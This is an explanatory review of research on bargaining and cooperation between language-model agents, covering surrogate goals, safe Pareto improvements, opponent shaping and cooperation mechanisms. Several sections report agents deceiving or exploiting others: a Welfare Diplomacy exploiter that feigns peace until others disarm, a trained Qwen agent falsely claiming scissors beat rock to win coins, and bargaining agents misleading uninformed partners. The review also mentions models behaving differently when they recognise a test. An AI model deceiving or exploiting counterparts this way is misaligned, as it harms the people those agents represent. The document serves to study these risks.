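One kind of SPI is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent's owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that handles such threats, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead,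 which would cost her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and his agent refuses 30% of threats. With the surrogate goal, his expected loss from threats that Alice carries out falls from $300 to zero, while Alice gets what she demands, and pays to carry out her threats, as often as before. For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal, and she needs some reason to threaten that goal instead of the original one. To give her a reason, DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal.

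Another kind of SPI is simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a similar example, in which two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory hold a lottery for it instead. Each party's chance of winning the lottery equals the chance it would have had of winning the war.

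Both methods leave each side's demands unchanged. Lower demands would make an agent easier to exploit, and higher ones would make conflict more likely, so a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) that changes neither side's demands avoids both problems. It also doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair. However, agents may change their demands once they know that failing to agree will do less harm.

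### When agents would agree to an SPI

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. In their model, programs read each other's code, and a renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever bargaining program an agent would have used by default:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
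3. If that outcome is wasteful, it compares the improvements that the two programs would accept. If they agree on one, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

For example, suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting for their users. The payoffs to the first and second user are 3 and 1 for slot 1, 1 and 3 for slot 2, 1 and 1 for slot 3, and 0 each for no meeting. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, there is no meeting. With renegotiation programs, the assistants could still insist at first and then fall back to slot 3.

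The agents might also disagree about the fallback, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and have a shared rule choose from the overlap. They prove that under certain assumptions, each agent gets at least its payoff from the Pareto-optimal outcome it likes least. This minimum is 1 for each agent in the scheduling game. In the concert game, it is 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. A lottery with equal chances of Bach, Stravinsky and a mismatch could give these expected payoffs.

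The assumptions are demanding. The agents must know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently and be able to verify each other's code. An agent that is otherwise indifferent must choose to accept more outcomes. Each agent must also be certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents won't always have reason to accept fallbacks better than the guarantee.

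DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda lists several ways the argument could fail, one of which is that agents may bargain harder because they expect a fallback. This can happen in the concert game if the fallback payoffs of 2 and 1 replace the zeros in the table of flexible and insistent agents. An insistent agent then does better than a flexible one against a flexible partner and equally well against an insistent partner, so insisting no longer carries any risk. If both agents therefore insist, they get 2 and 1. The fallback would then leave both worse off than in the earlier equilibrium, where each insisted a third of the time and they averaged 2.67 and 1.33.

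The proposed safeguard is to join an SPI only with agents whose demands don't depend on whether their partner takes part, a condition DiGiovanni calls participation independence. This condition may not be strict enough. An agent could demand 60% from everyone because it expects most partners to accept a fallback, even though it would demand only 50% from a partner it knew wouldn't accept one. A stronger condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out, but researchers haven't settled whether it is necessary.

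Agents that refuse to take part might also bargain harder against agents that take part. DiGiovanni answers that an agent can withhold the fallback from anyone who does this, which removes the incentive. But this argument would fail if a counterpart set its demands using a crude signal, such as whether an agent uses SPIs at all, instead of examining the exact terms.

Incompatible SPIs are a smaller worry, since announcing sets of outcomes solves the problem up to the guaranteed payoffs. Verification is harder because each agent has to know how the other *would have* bargained in circumstances that never arose, and reading a complex system's code may not reveal this. DiGiovanni suggests surrogate goals could help. If an owner gives an AI a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to it, others may only need to verify that the goal changed. Whether this works is an open research question.

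The most specific objection, from Lukas Finnveden, is that the 2024 algorithm offers the fallback to any counterpart running the same general kind of program, however aggressively that program negotiates. A counterpart therefore risks little by holding out for more, so it is hard to defend the assumption that nobody will punish the offer. DiGiovanni accepts that the algorithm needs reworking. The likely fix is to make the offer only if the counterpart doesn't negotiate harder in response. This looks straightforward, but DiGiovanni hadn't confirmed it formally when the agenda appeared.

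### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat, in this case a threat to burn money, like an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. The model was meant to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as it had originally given in to ordinary threats.

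They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The third used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The final prompt contained no indication that the original threat was harmless to the user. The fourth was the same as the third, except that a fine-tuned model did the translating.

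A surrogate goal should affect only how the model responds to threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues also built 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The last column shows roughly how much each method changed the model's probability of acting in these scenarios.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in scenarios without threats |
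|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three separate prompts | Close second | 1–5% |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5% |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-prompt method because it matched the desired responses almost as well as fine-tuning did and had fewer side effects. It also had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The single prompt substantially lowered some models' scores, including those of Claude 3 Opus, mostly because the model refused more questions. Under the three-prompt method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

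The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably. At first, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts to correct this. The scenarios were fixed texts with a choice between giving in and refusing. No second agent decided which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real opponent would switch to the harmless threat or demand more once it knew about the surrogate goal.

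## What tests on language-model agents show

Language models learn from human text, which includes many examples of cooperation, so they may not behave like the idealised players of game theory. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), an early test, adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven countries negotiate and fight over supply centres. In the adapted version, a country earns a point each year for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. All seven do well if they disarm together, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

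GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than random play when each played all seven countries. Mukobi and colleagues then gave some countries to an exploiter, which played like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for conquest, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. Even a single exploiter could take advantage of the other models, which went on disarming next to aggressive neighbours and attributed peaceful motives to the exploiter long after its attacks began. The models tested, all from 2023 or earlier (versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2), could cooperate but couldn't deter a defector.

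### Training agents to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train this missing reciprocity into a model. Their main test is a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds:

1. Each agent gets a private hand: rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.
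2. Each agent sends the other a message.
3. Both request a number of coins. If the requests exceed ten in total, the agents share the coins in proportion to what they asked for.
4. Both agents see the hands and requests before the next round.

Two cooperative agents tell each other the truth and give all ten coins to whichever agent has the winning hand. Each gets 100 points in half the rounds, for an average of 50 points per round. Two greedy agents always request all ten coins and get five each, for an average of 27.5 points. An agent can guarantee itself this average by always requesting all ten coins, because it then gets at least five.

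Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raised the model's own payoff. It made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy in three games, including Trust-and-Split and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. Asking for more brings an agent more coins in that round, whatever the other agent requests. The method treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, so it does not account for that agent also learning to ask for more.

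Piche and colleagues instead use Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that earlier researchers developed for small neural networks. An action's advantage is how much better than average things turned out after it. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to *a*, its advantage to the agent taking it. Advantage Alignment replaces *a* with *a* + *βHb*, where *b* is the action's advantage to the other agent, *H* is the sum of the agent's own advantages earlier in the game, with recent rounds counting most, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term.

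Training also reinforces actions that help the agent's partner when the agent has been doing well (*H* is positive), and actions that hurt its partner when it has been doing badly (*H* is negative). The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. Training requires access to both agents' payoffs, but the trained agent doesn't need to see its partner's payoffs.

The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. "Greedy" agents were trained on their own payoff, and "summed" agents were trained on the sum of the two payoffs.

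| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed with summed | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy agent, the summed agent falls 10 points below its guaranteed value, while the Advantage Alignment agent falls 1.3 points below. With a copy of itself, the Advantage Alignment agent captures about 63% of what cooperation could add. ARCTIC captured about 41% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the games are too different for a close comparison.

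The average of 41.6 covers eight training runs, of which six learned to cooperate and two turned greedy. If the two greedy runs scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. A developer using this method would have to test each trained agent before trusting it.

The last row of the table shows some exploitation of cooperators, but the two greedy runs could account for the whole gap. In a similar game without messages, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 against unconditional cooperators, who got 102.7. Two fully exploitative runs out of eight would explain only about half of that difference. Like PrudentBot, these agents take advantage of partners that never retaliate, though the partners still get more than the 82.5 that greedy agents get against each other in that game.

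A tougher test is to freeze an agent and train a new one to beat it. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the most reward. But a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, after about 50 training steps. The Qwen model sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort and spent its reasoning on arithmetic, so it might have caught the lie at a higher setting. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had the same result.

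The successful Advantage Alignment runs all used Qwen2.5-7B. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Simply prompting Qwen to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two games about splitting coins and items.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Opponent shaping can also be used to exploit other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes M-FOS, a 2022 method that learned by itself to extort other learners in the way Press and Dyson had described. However, M-FOS cooperated with copies of itself, and when its developers trained it on the average payoff of both players, it led its partners to cooperate fully.

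Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, traced how extortion can turn into cooperation. They worked with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and broke the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
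2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, whose habit of adapting made it give in.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then, as training reinforced the change, from one game to the next.

Two extorters with fixed strategies end up defecting against each other. Here both were still learning, so each could respond to the other's pressure by cooperating more.

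The full process also worked all at once, with agents that played half their games against random strategies and half against another learner. Cooperation collapsed when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies or told the agents whom they were facing. In both cases the agents no longer needed to learn to adapt during a game, so their opponents had no such adaptation to exploit through extortion.

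These agents were small recurrent networks, not language models. Weis and colleagues expect the result to carry over, because language models also adapt to what happens in a conversation and train on varied behaviour. This hasn't been shown yet, and even in the small networks, one of the two training methods produced some pairs of extorters that moved towards cooperation and later fell back to defection.

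### Changing the rules instead of the agent

A developer can train its own agent but not the agents it will meet. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, therefore left the agents alone and changed the rules of the game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pricing game in which sellers undercut each other, an investment game that depends on trust, and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. They compared four mechanisms:

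- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record.
- **Mediators:** an agent can hand its move to a third party whose rules everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

The agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

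A good mediator or contract removes the risk of cooperating. For example, a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, two players who delegate get 3/4 each, and one who delegates alone still gets at least 1/4. A contract could instead require anyone who defects on a cooperator to pay that cooperator 1/2. Defecting on a cooperator would then yield 1/2 instead of 1, and cooperating with a defector would yield 1/2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player does.

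The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. In all four games, 0 is also the guaranteed value. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
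| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, with former partners' records | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games and scored −0.13, making it the only model to fall below its guaranteed value. The others averaged between 0.09 and 0.14, partly at GPT-4o's expense.

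Contracts produced the highest average payoff, but the models shared it unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from universal cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Claude still got far more than its guaranteed value, so it was exploited at most in the sense of getting less than a fair share.

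Selection starts with equal numbers of each model and runs for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, it eliminates GPT-4o, the one model that others can exploit, and payoffs fall even lower. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, it favours models that cooperate with one another, and GPT-4o is again selected against because it earns the least under all three. These results are encouraging for cooperation, but selection chose only among these six agents. Unlike the work of Piche and colleagues, the experiment didn't train new agents to exploit the survivors. It also enforced every contract and mediator perfectly, which in practice requires a third party that all sides trust.

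### Why reputation did badly

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms if future rounds are likely enough. For reputation, the proof also assumes that agents see the records of a partner's former partners, which should help them tell a greedy defection from a justified punishment. In practice, this extra information lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23.

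The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so a good record didn't help an agent. They did punish bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. In the pricing and public-goods games, the non-Gemini agents defected in 50–100% of first rounds, so many agents had bad records from the start.

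Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators are easier for a model to understand than reputation. A contract states how payoffs change, while a reputation record leaves the agent to guess what its partner will do next. The agents in CoopEval also had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. A reputation system with explicit norms might do better, so the low scores are evidence only against the two reputation designs tested.

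A related experiment suggests that models can also trust the wrong signals. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told agents how similar they were to their partners. According to Tewolde, cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, and it made little difference whether the score came from meaningful tests or arbitrary controls. A defector that could fake a high score might therefore obtain cooperation without returning it.

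### Credulity in bargaining

Newer models mislead each other when they bargain, but don't gain much from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over groceries for up to six rounds. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each against a copy of itself. In some trials, one agent knew both the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, while the other knew only its own limit.

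GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. The informed agents scored 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, which means they mostly misled without telling outright lies. The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, so they were slightly too trusting. Uninformed buyers still got 58–70% of the gain from the trade and uninformed sellers 62–68%, although theory predicts that the informed side should take most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side opening with ambitious offers and the informed side conceding towards them.

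The uninformed agents were therefore safe mainly because their counterparts were poor at using what they knew. This protection disappeared when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to increase its own bargaining profit against an untrained copy, in some runs as the buyer and in others as the seller. Prices moved in the trained agent's favour by 35–47% of the available gain, and it became less honest. In one set of runs, the average price rose above the most the buyer was willing to pay, so buyers lost money on deals they could have refused. When both sides trained together, they closed fewer deals and the total gain fell.

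### Cooperation or incompetence?

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that an agent may cooperate in a toy game because it is bad at pursuing its goals, and that testers could mistake this for a safe disposition. Results from simple games may also mislead because such games appear in training data, small changes in wording can alter a model's choices, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

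GPT-4o's behaviour in CoopEval supports the objection. It sometimes worked out which action was best whatever the others did, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". It would have ranked as the most cooperative of the six models on a test that measured only how often they cooperated. The choice of game also affects how often models cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a common pool. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. But in CoopEval's games, Claude and Gemini almost always defected when they had no mechanism to help them cooperate.

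The objection is weaker against the results with mechanisms. When the CoopEval models explained their decisions, they most often cited their own payoff and the game's equilibrium. GPT-4o, the weakest strategist, did worst under mediators, while Claude and both Gemini agents scored above 0.85. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but incompetence is unlikely to produce this pattern. Piche and colleagues train an opponent against a frozen agent, which also helps answer the objection because the opponent doesn't need to be competent at the start. This method can prove that an agent is exploitable, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

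The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes separately measuring the properties that make cooperation succeed or fail. Its list covers an agent's motives, understanding of others, communication and commitments, response to norms, and strategic skill. Specific entries include how well the agent judges trustworthiness, what it assumes about strangers, and how exploitable it is, including whether it protects itself or penalizes exploiters. The surrogate-goal experiment came close to this approach by measuring responses to one kind of threat across many scenarios. Separate measurements still have to predict how agents will interact, and the Foundation accepts that simulated games are useful for checking those predictions.

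The newest models named in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released before July 2026. More capable models could be better both at spotting a false claim about scissors and rock and at exploiting private information. Tests that pair a model only with copies of itself can't separate the two effects, because both sides improve together.
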